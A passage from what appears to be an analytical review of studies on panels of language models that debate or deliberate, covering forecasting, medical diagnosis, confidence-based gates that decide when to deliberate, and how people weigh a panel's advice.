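The safest test uses one comparison per item. For the World Cup, the average of the consensus forecasts was more accurate than the average of the individual forecasts in 31 of the 44 events (*p* = 0.0016). The main text doesn't include the equivalent test for the disks or the papers. A firm that runs its own trial should count ten panels on one contract as one observation.

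The methods also used different amounts of computation. Each member could reason privately for up to 900 tokens before every message, so a seven-word remark might follow a page of hidden reasoning. A three-round chat would add nine such calls to the three that produced the first answers. More independent answers would not necessarily have closed the gap in accuracy, since the average of 36 separate estimates of the disks was less accurate than the average of twelve consensus estimates. But nobody tested whether one model that reasoned for as long as the whole panel would have done as well.

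For the World Cup, the researchers also compared the models with the odds on Polymarket. The models knew only the names of the teams, and their training data ended at least ten months before the tournament, while the people who set the odds had followed the news. Even so, the panel's accuracy was not significantly different from the market's (*p* = 0.26), and a Bayesian test gave moderate evidence of no difference. But there were only 44 events, and the market's favourite won 35 of them, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. The plain average of the models' forecasts was not clearly worse than the market either (*p* = 0.067). The result is impressive for small models, but it is little evidence of what the discussion added.

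What such a trial can prove also depends on how it measures accuracy. For the paper ratings, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues counted a rating as accurate if it was close to the conference's decision to accept the paper for a talk or reject it, and they acknowledge that those decisions are unreliable. A panel that scores better on this test has become better at predicting what reviewers decide, which is useful to an author choosing where to submit, but an editor who wants to know which papers are sound needs a different measure.

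### When one member beats the panel

In three of the four tasks, the researchers could have got better results by averaging a single model's answers without discussion. Gemini's average was more accurate than the panel's consensus on the disks and the World Cup. On the papers, Claude's average was more accurate than the consensus, and Gemini's was less accurate.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that a mixed panel is valuable because nobody has to know in advance which member is best. The results on the disks give this some support. A model picked at random would have had an average squared error of 0.230, compared with 0.164 for the panel. A panel reduces the risk of relying on the wrong model, but it loses some accuracy because the best model's opinion counts for only a third.

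But most firms often face the same kinds of question. A firm that forecasts late deliveries every week will soon have hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes, and it can use them to find its best model. Gemini's lead on the disks was so consistent that a few photographs with known counts would probably have been enough to identify it as the best model. The argument for insurance is strongest when a firm has no record to consult, either because the decision is new or because the outcome takes years to appear.

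We can't tell from Schneider and Schramm's trial whether the best member would have beaten the mixed panel. Three copies of Claude Sonnet had a log loss of about 0.44, which looks better than any mixed panel's result. But each panel of identical models answered only a third of the questions, and Sonnet's third may have been easier. Researchers can avoid this problem by having every model answer every question and reporting each member's score beside the panel's.

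A middle course is to average all the members' answers but give more weight to members with better records. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* tested whether debate improves on such an average, using a panel of different models and 1,219 photographs of diseased plants. Debate did not improve on the average, which was still limited by the strongest member, but it did substantially improve the weakest member, an open-source model. The most persuasive member was not always the most accurate, so a firm should base the weights on past results rather than on which member wins the debate.

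How the panel settles on its answer may also matter. After the chat about the disks, the researchers asked each member privately for a final estimate. These estimates were at least as accurate as the consensus for all fourteen photographs. On the conference papers, members mostly repeated the agreed rating, so asking again did not help. Asking privately takes one more call per member and seems worth trying wherever the answer is a number.

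### Giving members different evidence

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of dividing the evidence among members, using 375 yes/no questions from Polymarket with up to 30 documents each. All three members received the half of the documents that best matched the question, and the software divided the rest among them. The members made forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The final calculation gave more weight to members whose probabilities were further from 50%. The researchers then changed one feature of this setup at a time.

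| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full design | 0.178 |
| Every member sees every document | 0.193 |
| Members exchange forecasts without reasons | 0.211 |
| No exchange | 0.206 |
| A second exchange | 0.196 |
| Equal weights in the final calculation | 0.196 |

On these figures, dividing the documents and exchanging reasons both improved the forecasts. But the scores vary between runs. Three runs of the full design averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the score of 0.178 was lucky. Against that average, the benefit of dividing the documents shrinks from 0.015 to 0.004, well within the variation between runs. The version in which every member saw everything might also average a different score over three runs.

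The benefit of the exchange itself holds up better. Three runs averaged 0.208 without it and 0.189 with it (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger forecaster in this test, improved from 0.184 to 0.163, while the weaker Llama 4 Scout improved only from 0.209 to 0.204. With GPT-5.4-mini, members improved only when they exchanged reasons, and sharing forecasts alone did not help. In the disk-counting task, models that saw only each other's numbers improved, but less than those that talked. A designer who wants to save tokens should therefore try shortening the reasons before removing them.

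An example from Li and colleagues shows how the exchange helped. The question was whether buyers had committed more than $1.8 billion to the sale of a new cryptocurrency. One member, whose documents described huge demand, put the chance at 86%. The other two had found the official figure of $1.39 billion and put the chance at 12% and 3%. After reading their reasons, the first member lowered its estimate to 11%. A single copy with all the documents had answered 95%, apparently because it missed the official figure among more than twenty documents.

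This is a good reason to divide a long file, but it is hardly forecasting. One of the documents stated that the market had already settled on "no". Another question asked whether the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $4,600 in a certain week, and the documents gave the highest price reached that week. At least some of the 375 questions therefore tested whether members could find and interpret a reported fact. The results may apply better to searching a case file than to predicting what a competitor will do.

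The same paper reports a failure that dividing the file among the members did not prevent. All three members had reports of strikes in June, and each put the chance that Israel would strike Iran by 30 November at 98%. After the exchange they were at 99.5% or higher, and the market resolved to "no". The joint forecast's Brier score was 0.99, only slightly worse than the 0.96 for a forecast of 98%. Log loss would have risen from 3.9 to 5.5, which better reflects the harm to anyone who had bet on the panel's extra confidence.

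Schneider and Schramm had also expected the exchange to help more when members held different information, but mixed panels gained about the same either way. Their trial couldn't test the idea properly, because the extra information was of little use. Members who received it did not forecast significantly better than members who received none. Dividing the information among members also doubled the spread of the changes in mixed panels, so the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.047 or more, over twice the observed effect.

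Dividing the evidence among models therefore remains promising but lacks good experimental support. A firm can test it cheaply on long files by comparing a panel that divides the documents with one in which every model reads everything. It should run both versions several times, because either could do better by chance in a single run.

### Medical diagnosis

Diagnosis is among the most studied uses of medical AI agents, according to the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the best-known panel, Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give its diagnosis. Another model holds the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for,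 and the researchers add up the price of the tests.

The "panel" is a single model playing five doctors with different jobs. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one looks for cheaper tests, and one checks the work for errors. These roles don't each give an independent diagnosis, so the panel's result can't be compared with a vote among them. The table shows the main results, all using OpenAI's o3 except those for the human doctors.

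| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors (56 of the cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, combined by a further panel | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors in the headline comparison did far worse, but they were generalists who weren't allowed to consult colleagues, books or search engines. The comparison with o3 alone matters more for deciding whether to deliberate. The panel without a budget got about ten more cases right out of 304, a difference that chance could explain. Its clear advantage was that it saved $3,115 per case in tests, for about $0.15 of computation. Under the break-even rule, that saving means the panel paid for itself whether or not it made fewer mistakes.

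Even that saving may not come from deliberation. The instructions for o3 alone were to order tests and ask questions until it could make a diagnosis. Only the panel's instructions mentioned cost and called for keeping a list of possible diseases. Nori and colleagues didn't test one doctor-like role working alone with all the panel's instructions. The combined panels were significantly more accurate than o3 alone, but combining several separate runs of o3 might have raised its accuracy too.

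*MeDxAgent* (2026) gives some idea of how much instructions can contribute. It also uses one model in several roles, here GPT-4o, and asks the patient questions before making a diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 47.1% for the basic version to 57.4% for the full system. Better instructions and question order accounted for 5.7 of those 10.3 points, before the researchers added four specialised agents. Three of the four lowered accuracy by one or two points when added alone, but removing any of them from the full system also lowered accuracy. Someone who tested the roles one at a time could therefore have rejected a combination that worked.

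Such designs help weaker models more. Nori and colleagues ran the orchestrator on models from several developers and found that it raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with significant improvements for all except o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. They suggest that the panel provides a discipline that weaker models lack. If so, the accuracy gain could shrink further with today's models, which are stronger than o3.

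One case shows how discussion can help a panel choose the right question when it can ask for more information, which a fixed file doesn't allow. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 settled on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, so it asked about this. The patient admitted it, and a test confirmed the answer, at a total cost of $795. The panel's five roles could not have learned from discussion alone what the patient had drunk.

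None of these results shows how a panel would perform on ordinary patients. The journal cases included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) describes a panel of four doctors and a supervisor, all played by GPT-4, that did better than a single model, but all 302 cases were rare diseases. The review mentions a simulated panel of physicians that did better than general doctors on emergency admissions, but this too was in a controlled benchmark.

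One method could easily work better on rare cases and another on common ones. Suppose that five of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a rare disease, and that a panel of models finds two more of them than a single model does. Because the panel questions obvious diagnoses, it also sends some of the other 995 patients for biopsies they don't need. If a missed case costs $100,000 and an unnecessary biopsy $5,000, the panel loses its advantage once it orders 40 such biopsies, or about one for every 25 patients without the disease. A trial limited to patients with rare diseases would record the two extra cases found but none of the unnecessary biopsies.

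## Selecting individual cases for deliberation

Even within a well-defined class of cases, deliberation would improve some answers and make others worse. A gate is a rule or small model meant to separate these cases by determining, for each one, whether the panel deliberates or the system keeps its existing answer. In published tests, gates have often cut the compute used for deliberation by more than half with little loss of accuracy. There is much less evidence that they can identify the cases that need deliberation.

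### What a gate has to predict

The gate that selects cases for deliberation needs to predict whether deliberation will correct more answers than it spoils in similar cases. Knowing that the first answer is probably wrong is not enough to predict this net effect. The figures below are invented, and each is a share of all questions of that kind.

| Kind of question | First answer wrong | Deliberation mends | Deliberation spoils | Net effect |
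|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file lacks the deciding fact | 70% | 2% | 4% | −2 points |
| A clause has two plausible readings | 45% | 12% | 14% | −2 points |
| A long calculation | 25% | 20% | 1% | +19 points |
| A simple lookup | 2% | 1% | 2% | −1 point |

A gate that ranked questions by their chance of error would send the first two kinds to the panel before the calculations, even though the panel does more good than harm only on the calculations.

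Yoa and colleagues describe real cases of this sort, in which a critic found the flaw in a model's solution and the model accepted the criticism but still couldn't work out the right answer. The gate had correctly predicted an error, but the extra tokens the system used didn't correct it.

The difference is easier to see in a formula. Suppose the first answer is right with probability *p*, and deliberation mends a share *m* of wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of right ones. Its net effect is then

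(1 − *p*)*m* − *ps*

Most gates estimate only *p*. That is enough if *m* and *s* are about the same in every case, because deliberation then helps whenever *p* is below *m* / (*m* + *s*). If some mistakes are much easier to mend than others, the gate also needs information about *m*.

### How much a perfect gate could gain

The oracle gap is how much accuracy would improve if the best method were always chosen for each case, compared with using the single best method for every case. Hu and colleagues measured it for two small open models on 300 questions that require combining facts from several passages. They let each method write at most 960 tokens per question, but debate used far more of that allowance than the vote did.

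| Model | One call | Vote of three | Debate | Perfect choice | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% | 14.0 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% | 13.7 points |

On 150 school mathematics problems, the gaps were 7.3 and 4.7 points.

The 14-point gap overstates what a gate could gain, because part of it is luck that no gate could predict. For example, if two methods answer yes/no questions by separate coin tosses, each is right 50% of the time, and at least one is right 75% of the time. The oracle gap is then 25 points, but a gate can recover none of it.

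With only two methods, the oracle gap equals the smaller of the help rate and the hurt rate. A perfect gate would improve on the vote by the help rate and on debate by the hurt rate, and the gap is the improvement over the better method. For Llama, debate helped in 47 of the 300 cases and hurt in 37 compared with the vote, so the gap was 12.3 points. For Ministral, it helped in 27 and hurt in 33, so the gap was 9.0 points. (The paper's text gives Ministral's hurt rate as 15.7%, but the counts in its table come to 11.0%.) A large gap can therefore mean that debate changes many answers more or less at random.

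### Gates that use the model's confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write, and software can use these probabilities to measure confidence with almost no extra computation. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) introduces a gate called DOWN based on this idea.

1. One model answers the question and gives its reason.
2. The software averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. If the model doesn't reveal them, it asks the model to state its confidence as a number.
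3. If the score is above a threshold, the system returns the answer after a single call.
4. Otherwise, two more members answer. Each member reads the other two responses and their confidence scores, then revises its own. A vote settles the answer after six calls, or a judge does so after a seventh.

Eo's team chose the threshold by comparing 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They rated each by its accuracy and by the share of questions that skipped the debate. They penalised thresholds that were clearly less accurate than the best one, or that skipped the debate on almost all or almost no questions. This rating gives similar weight to accuracy and to skipping debate, however serious a mistake would be.

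On 756 reasoning questions based on short stories, GPT-4o-mini scored 57.1% with the gate, using an average of 1.8 calls per question. It scored 57.3% when it debated every question, using six calls each, and 55.9% with a vote of nine.

The evidence for the reported accuracy gains is weaker. On the same questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.8% with the gate and 56.3% with one call, a difference of eleven questions. But the gate averaged 1.02 calls per question, so it sent only about three questions to debate. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as a different prompt. On 229 yes/no questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.7% both with one call and with debate on every question. With the gate, it scored 71.2%, or one more correct answer.

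*From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) provides clearer evidence that confidence can separate useful debates from harmful ones. The system reads pairs of statements from student essays and decides whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash first gives a probability for each label. If the highest is above 70%, the system accepts that label. Otherwise, two debaters argue for the two most likely labels over two rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the debate.

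| Pairs debated | Number | Changed for the better | Changed for the worse | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,407 | 249 | 236 | +13 |
| The least certain 14% | 332 | 84 | 48 | +36 |
| The remaining 86% | 2,075 | 165 | 188 | −23 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 84 to 48 (*p* is about 0.002), so the gate improved on the first model's answers. But the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a stronger model than the one that gave those answers. Asking it once about each uncertain pair, without a debate, might have done as well, but nobody tested that.

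In another condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every pair alone. It scored 0.578 when the three labels counted equally, compared with 0.585 for the gated debate. Baba and Chudziak didn't test whether this difference was significant, and only 42 of the pairs were attacks, so a few answers could change the score noticeably. When labels were weighted by how common they were, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoning step by step scored higher than the gated debate, 0.684 to 0.672.

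### A leader that consults one peer at a time

The average token probability over a whole response can be high even when the final answer has a low probability. If 99 tokens each have a probability of 98% and a one-token final answer has a probability of 40%, the average is still about 97%. LASE, built by Yoa and colleagues, uses only the tokens in the final answer. It flags the answer as uncertain if the probability of its least probable token falls below a threshold, or if the probabilities at any token are spread too widely over the alternatives.

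A leader model answers first, and the system stops if the answer passes both tests. Otherwise, a peer acting as devil's advocate criticizes the answer. If the leader's revised answer is still uncertain, a second peer offers hints, and then a third acts as a senior expert. The leader revises its answer after each peer responds, and the process ends as soon as an answer passes. The peers are copies of the same model with different instructions, and all are told not to give the answer themselves.

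On 500 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% with LASE, compared with 80.0% for one call and 86.4% for a vote of seven. LASE beat the vote by only four problems but used about a fifth as many tokens. GPT-4.1-mini gained less, scoring 74.2% with LASE, compared with 73.0% for one call and 73.8% for the vote.

Yoa and colleagues also prove that using the gate costs less than consulting every time, provided that the gate skips some cases and a consultation isn't free. If the first answer costs *A*, a consultation costs *B*, and the gate flags a share *u* of cases, the expected cost is *A* + *uB*, compared with *A* + *B* for consulting every time. The theorem doesn't show that LASE costs less than a small vote, because it compares the gate only with the same consultation applied to every case.

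Their guarantee of better accuracy needs stronger conditions:

- When the leader is uncertain, the peers it consults must provide a response that points toward the right answer with probability at least *ρ*.
- Such a response must raise the leader's chance of being right by at least *δ*.
- Without such a response, the leader must on average do no worse than if it had kept its first answer.

LASE then improves on the leader alone by at least *uρδ*. If the gate flags 22% of cases, *ρ* is 50% and *δ* is 20 points, the gain is at least 2.2 points. This result depends heavily on the third condition, which rules out a net loss from bad advice, a problem that made answers worse in many trials of debate. A firm would have to test that condition on its own cases.

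### A classifier trained on self-criticism

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) bases its gate on more than a confidence score. In a single call, the model answers step by step, argues against its own answer, and then states its final choice and its confidence in each side. Software turns the question and the response into 41 features, including counts of words such as "maybe" and "however", sentence complexity and question type. A small neural network converts these features into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.7, two debaters argue before a judge for up to five rounds.

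Fan and colleagues trained the network on medical research questions and questions about photographs, then tested it on six other question sets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82.0% with the gate and used 1,300 tokens per question. A vote of five scored 77.3% and used 3,482 tokens, while debate on every question scored 81.9% and used 4,034.

In the table, the last two columns follow from the paper's counts of answers that debate helped and hurt.

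| Question set | One call | Debate on everything | iMAD | Perfect gate | Oracle gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical exams | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 2% |
| MMLU, professional exams | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 93.7% | −7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 90.4% | 60% |
| OKVQA, pictures and outside knowledge | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 93.2% | 15% |
| VQA-v2, everyday pictures | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 86.7% | 5% |
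| ScienceQA, school science | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 93.9% | 31% |

On most of these sets, the gate mainly matched the accuracy of full debate with much less computation. The exception is school mathematics, where iMAD gained 13.5 points over a single call, but that baseline is surprisingly low. Yoa and colleagues got 88.4% from a single call to the same model on variations of the same problems, so some of the gain may come from a prompt or answer format that lowered the single call's score.

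The breakdown of debates on MedQA is more promising. The gate sent to debate 60% of the wrong answers that debate would correct, but only 9% of those that debate would leave wrong. The features therefore seem to help predict which mistakes debate can correct. However, debate was also more likely to spoil the right answers that the gate selected, overturning 31% of them compared with 7% of those that the gate held back. The gate may be detecting answers that the model would readily change, whether they are right or wrong.

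Fan and colleagues first trained the network to predict whether debate would help, but this worked poorly, so they trained it to predict whether the first answer was right. With the first target, the network learned to skip almost every debate, because debate corrected an answer in only about 6–9% of the training cases. Chance also affected the labels, because a second debate on the same question could fail to correct an answer that the first had corrected. A firm with enough money could reduce this noise by deliberating several times on each training case and using the average net effect as the target.

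### Disagreement among cheap votes

Another gate samples several answers to the same question from one model and triggers deliberation when they differ. Hu and colleagues took three votes and measured their disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all three agree, 0.92 when they split two to one, and 1.58 when all three differ. They set the threshold at 1, so the gate started a debate only when all three votes differed. The results below are for Llama, with the vote as the baseline.

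| Three votes | Cases | Vote right | Debate helped | Debate hurt | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 52% | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| Two to one | 99 | 43% | 14 | 17 | −3 |
| All differ | 74 | 16% | 16 | 2 | +14 |

Llama scored 45.0% with the gate and 43.7% with debate on every case, its best single method. Ministral scored 50.7% with the gate and 49.0% with the vote, its best single method. These gains of 1.3 and 1.7 points recovered 11% and 19% of the two-method oracle gaps, respectively. Neither gain was statistically significant, nor was the combined estimate of 1.6 points (one-sided *p* = 0.125).

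The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that debate beat the vote when all three votes differed. For Llama, debate helped in 16 such cases and hurt in 2, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.001. For Ministral, it helped in 14 of 93 such cases and hurt in 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement can be used to tell where debate is safe but not where it is needed. Debate corrected 28% of Llama's wrong answers when the votes were unanimous, 25% when they split two to one, and 26% when all three differed, so disagreement barely helped predict which mistakes debate could correct. The counts suggest that disagreement was useful for selecting cases because it identified those in which the vote was usually wrong. Only 12 of the 74 votes in the last row were right, so there were few right answers for debate to change to wrong ones.

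Across all 300 cases, debate corrected 26% of the wrong votes and made 31% of the right ones wrong. At those average rates, the formula above gives a break-even accuracy of 46%, so debate should help only where the vote is right less than 46% of the time. Llama's unanimous votes were right 52% of the time, and debating them slightly lowered their accuracy.

More elaborate gates did no better. Hu and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on the disagreement and the lengths of the question and its context. On Llama, both scored lower than debating every case, and one never selected a case for debate. The training data included only 47 cases that debate had helped, so these results are weak evidence of what a larger training set could achieve.

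The gate also costs more than the paper estimates. Hu and colleagues estimate that 10,000 questions a day cost $16.19, assuming 3.6 calls per question. But three votes on every question and a seven-call debate on a quarter of them average about 4.7 calls per question, which costs about $21 a day at the paper's prices. That is roughly midway between the cost of voting alone and the cost of debating every question.

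### When every vote is wrong in the same way

The same paper's abstract states that 66% of the cases where debate helped had unanimous wrong votes, but the paper's table doesn't support this. For Llama, 31 of the 47 helped cases (66%) had low or moderate disagreement, which includes two-to-one splits. Only 17 (36%) had unanimous votes. For Ministral, 5 of the 27 helped cases had unanimous votes.

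Missed errors in unanimous votes are still a serious problem. Of Llama's 127 unanimous votes, 61 were wrong. Debate would have corrected 17 of these, but it would also have made 18 right answers wrong. A gate based only on disagreement cannot separate the two groups, because the votes were unanimous in both. Changing the threshold or adding training data would not fix this without another source of information.

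Shared error affects other gates too. In a test by Yoa and colleagues, 14.5% of answers were wrong even when the model gave every token in the answer a probability of at least 99%. They found that forcing a discussion of such confident mistakes often didn't help, because peers built on the same model tended to endorse the error. On MMLU, Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often sounded fluent and confident, and their gate skipped slightly more of the useful debates than it held.

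Asking a model to doubt its answers can make it abandon correct ones. Hu and colleagues asked Llama for one reason why each of 127 unanimous answers might be wrong, and then whether it wanted to change or keep the answer. It changed all of them, including the 66 that were right. The model may have given in to the challenge, or the wording of the prompt may have steered it toward "change". Because it made the same choice every time, its replies couldn't show which cases needed a debate. Fan and colleagues also ask the model to criticize itself, but their gate uses how the model argues rather than a simple choice to change or keep the answer.

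Better prospects come from information that the original votes didn't share:

- **A model from another family.** Replacing one of three votes with a different developer's model adds no calls and may turn a unanimous error into a disagreement. It won't expose every shared error, since frontier models from different providers also make many of the same mistakes.
- **An outside check.** When ordinary software can verify part of an answer, such as a total, a failed check is evidence of an error however many models agree.
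- **Fresh evidence.** A new search or a second document can give at least one member a reason to differ from the others.
- **A random audit.** The firm sends a small random share of the skipped cases to reviewers or to the panel. This corrects few mistakes directly, but it shows how many the gate misses. In a random sample of 20 of Llama's unanimous answers, a reviewer would have found about ten errors.

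The outside check is the best starting point where one exists, because it usually takes little effort and doesn't depend on another model's judgement. An audit is worth adding to any gate, since it can reveal kinds of error nobody thought to check for.

### Letting the stakes set the threshold

A gate also needs to account for the loss from a mistake, *L*, and the added cost of deliberation, *c*. If the gate can predict a single case's net effect, the break-even rule for classes applies to that case too, and the models should deliberate when the predicted effect exceeds *c*/*L*. The required net effect falls as the loss rises.

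When Llama's three votes all differed, debate produced a net gain of 14 correct answers in 74 cases, or 19 percentage points. At that rate, a debate that costs $0.0032 is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about two cents. If reading the transcript also takes $8 of someone's working time, the threshold rises to about $42. For Ministral, with a net gain of 5 points, the same thresholds are six cents and about $149. When Llama's votes were unanimous or split two to one, the net effect was negative, so debate isn't worthwhile however much a mistake costs.

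When the gate estimates the probability *p* that the first answer is right, the rule becomes: deliberate when

*p* < (*m* − *c*/*L*) / (*m* + *s*)

Suppose a firm's past cases show that its panel corrects 40% of wrong answers and changes 5% of right answers to wrong ones, and that deliberation costs $25.

| Loss from a mistake | Required net effect | Deliberate when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 50% | never |
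| $200 | 12.5% | 61% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 83% |
| $20,000 | 0.125% | 88.6% |
| $2 million | 0.00125% | 88.9% |

Suppose the first answer has an 80% chance of being right. There is a 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% chance that it is wrong and deliberation corrects it, and a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% chance that it is right and deliberation changes it to a wrong one. Deliberation therefore raises the chance of a right answer by 4 percentage points. That gain is worth $40 when $1,000 is at stake, which justifies the $25 cost of deliberation, but only $8 when $200 is at stake.

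The cut-off for *p* rises with the loss but never passes *m* / (*m* + *s*), which is 88.9%. Above that level of confidence, the panel would spoil more answers than it mended, however much was at stake. If a 5% chance of losing $2 million is still too high, the firm should pay for an outside check or a human review and keep the first answer until the review or check is complete.

The limit also depends heavily on the hurt rate. If the panel spoils 10% of right answers instead of 5%, the limit drops from 88.9% to 80%. On high-stakes cases, where *c*/*L* is close to zero, an error in estimating *m* or *s* can lead the firm to deliberate when it should not. A safer rule is to deliberate only when a cautious estimate of the net effect is above *c*/*L*.

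### How gates fail in use

A stakes-based threshold works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right in 80% of the cases to which it gives an 80% chance. The test by Yoa and colleagues covered 2,000 answers to competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 85.5% when the least probable answer token had a probability of at least 99%, and 50.9% when it had less than 50%. The score ranked answers fairly well but greatly overstated how often high-scoring answers were right.

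Under the rule above, a contract with $20,000 at stake would skip deliberation at a reported 99%. But at the true figure of 85.5%, deliberation has a net effect of 1.5 points, worth about $305, and costs $25. This estimate assumes that confident mistakes are as easy to correct as others, and Yoa and colleagues suspect that they are harder. The firm can avoid both problems by grouping past cases by score and using the net effect it observed in each group.

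The confidence numbers that a model states may also cluster, so a small change in the threshold can send many more cases to debate. In the study by Baba and Chudziak, raising the threshold from 70% to 75% increased the share of pairs debated from 14% to 48%, and the main score fell from 0.585 to 0.571.

Researchers can also make a gate look better than it is by choosing its threshold on the same questions they use to report results. Baba and Chudziak chose their threshold this way, although the score barely changed between thresholds of 60% and 70%. Fan and colleagues criticise DOWN for this, because its threshold depends on accuracy on labelled evaluation data. Yoa and colleagues tested different thresholds on the same problems they used for their main results. But accuracy with GPT-4.1-mini stayed between 73.8% and 75.1%, and the 74.2% they reported was not the highest, so the choice can't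 have inflated that result much.

If three thresholds are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard error of one percentage point, the best of the three will appear, on average, about 0.85 points more accurate than it is. Many of the gains in this section are no larger than this bias. A firm should choose its threshold on one set of past cases and measure its accuracy on another.

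A gate can also stop working when a developer replaces the underlying model, because scores from different models aren't on a common scale. On Eo and colleagues' yes/no questions, the number of calls implies that DOWN sent about 1% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to debate and 43% of Ministral 8B's. When Fan and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 nano and Qwen 3.0, they retrained the classifier and chose a new threshold for each model. They point out that a fixed classifier can't adjust if a model's behaviour changes after deployment.

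Recalibrating the confidence score solves only part of this problem, because a new model may also be better or worse at using criticism, which changes *m* and *s*. The firm should keep a set of past cases with known answers and test both the first answer and deliberation on them whenever a model changes. Until it has those results, the old threshold is a guess, and it is safer to return to whichever single method did best for that class.

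## When a person decides with a panel's advice

In many firms the panel only advises, and a person makes the decision. The result depends on both the quality of the advice and how well the person can tell right advice from wrong, so better advice doesn't guarantee better decisions.

### Better advice, worse decisions

Suppose an insurance examiner decides 1,000 claims with AI advice, first from one model and then from a panel. The figures are invented.

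| | One model | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with right advice | 800 | 850 |
| Right advice the examiner rejects | 40 (5%) | 17 (2%) |
| Wrong advice the examiner catches | 100 of 200 (50%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Right decisions | 860 | 848 |

The panel's advice is right 5 percentage points more often than the single model's, but the examiner's decisions are right 1.2 points less often when she uses it. She checked the single model's answers, but stopped checking with the panel because its members agreed and sounded confident. To decide as accurately as she did with the single model, she would have to catch 27 of the panel's 150 mistakes.

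Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. A display that only makes people more trusting reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which this happened. The AI was right in 75% of cases, and some participants could also see whether the separate parts of its advice agreed. Signs of agreement made people follow the advice more often, but no display helped them distinguish right advice from wrong. Across all conditions, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their accuracy was therefore about 64%, 11 points lower than the AI's.

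### How often a panel looks divided

A person who sees the members' separate answers will often see them disagree, even when the panel is working well. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out how often. Take *n* independent advisers who are each right with probability *p* on a question with two possible answers. All of them are right with probability *pⁿ* and all are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, so the person sees some disagreement with probability

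1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

For three advisers at 80%, that is 1 − 0.512 − 0.008 = 48%, although the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

As the panel grows, disagreement and a correct majority both become almost certain. Which does so faster depends on whether the chance of a unanimous panel or the chance of a wrong majority shrinks faster.

1. In a large panel, almost all unanimous votes are right, so the chance of no disagreement is close to *pⁿ*. Each additional adviser multiplies it by *p*.
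2. A wrong majority is usually a narrow one, with about half the advisers right. Any particular vote of that kind has a probability of about *p*^(*n*/2) × (1 − *p*)^(*n*/2).
3. There are roughly 2*ⁿ* such votes, ignoring a factor that changes slowly with *n*. The chance of a wrong majority therefore shrinks like (2√(*p*(1 − *p*)))*ⁿ*.
4. The two chances shrink at the same rate when *p* = 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Squaring both sides and dividing by *p* gives *p* = 4(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.8.

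| Accuracy of each adviser | Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of unanimity by | Each extra adviser multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

When each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a large panel is more likely to look divided than to have a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues mostly count a panel as divided only if each side has at least two votes. This changes how large the panel must be for the pattern to hold, but not the 80% boundary. By that count, a panel of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time is divided 95% of the time and has a correct majority 94% of the time.

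The boundary is a mathematical result, and the paper contains no data on how people react to a divided panel. Knowing how far to trust each kind of vote is more useful to a designer. If three independent advisers are each right 80% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time, but a two-to-one majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one adviser alone. It is therefore sensible to trust a divided panel less than a unanimous one.

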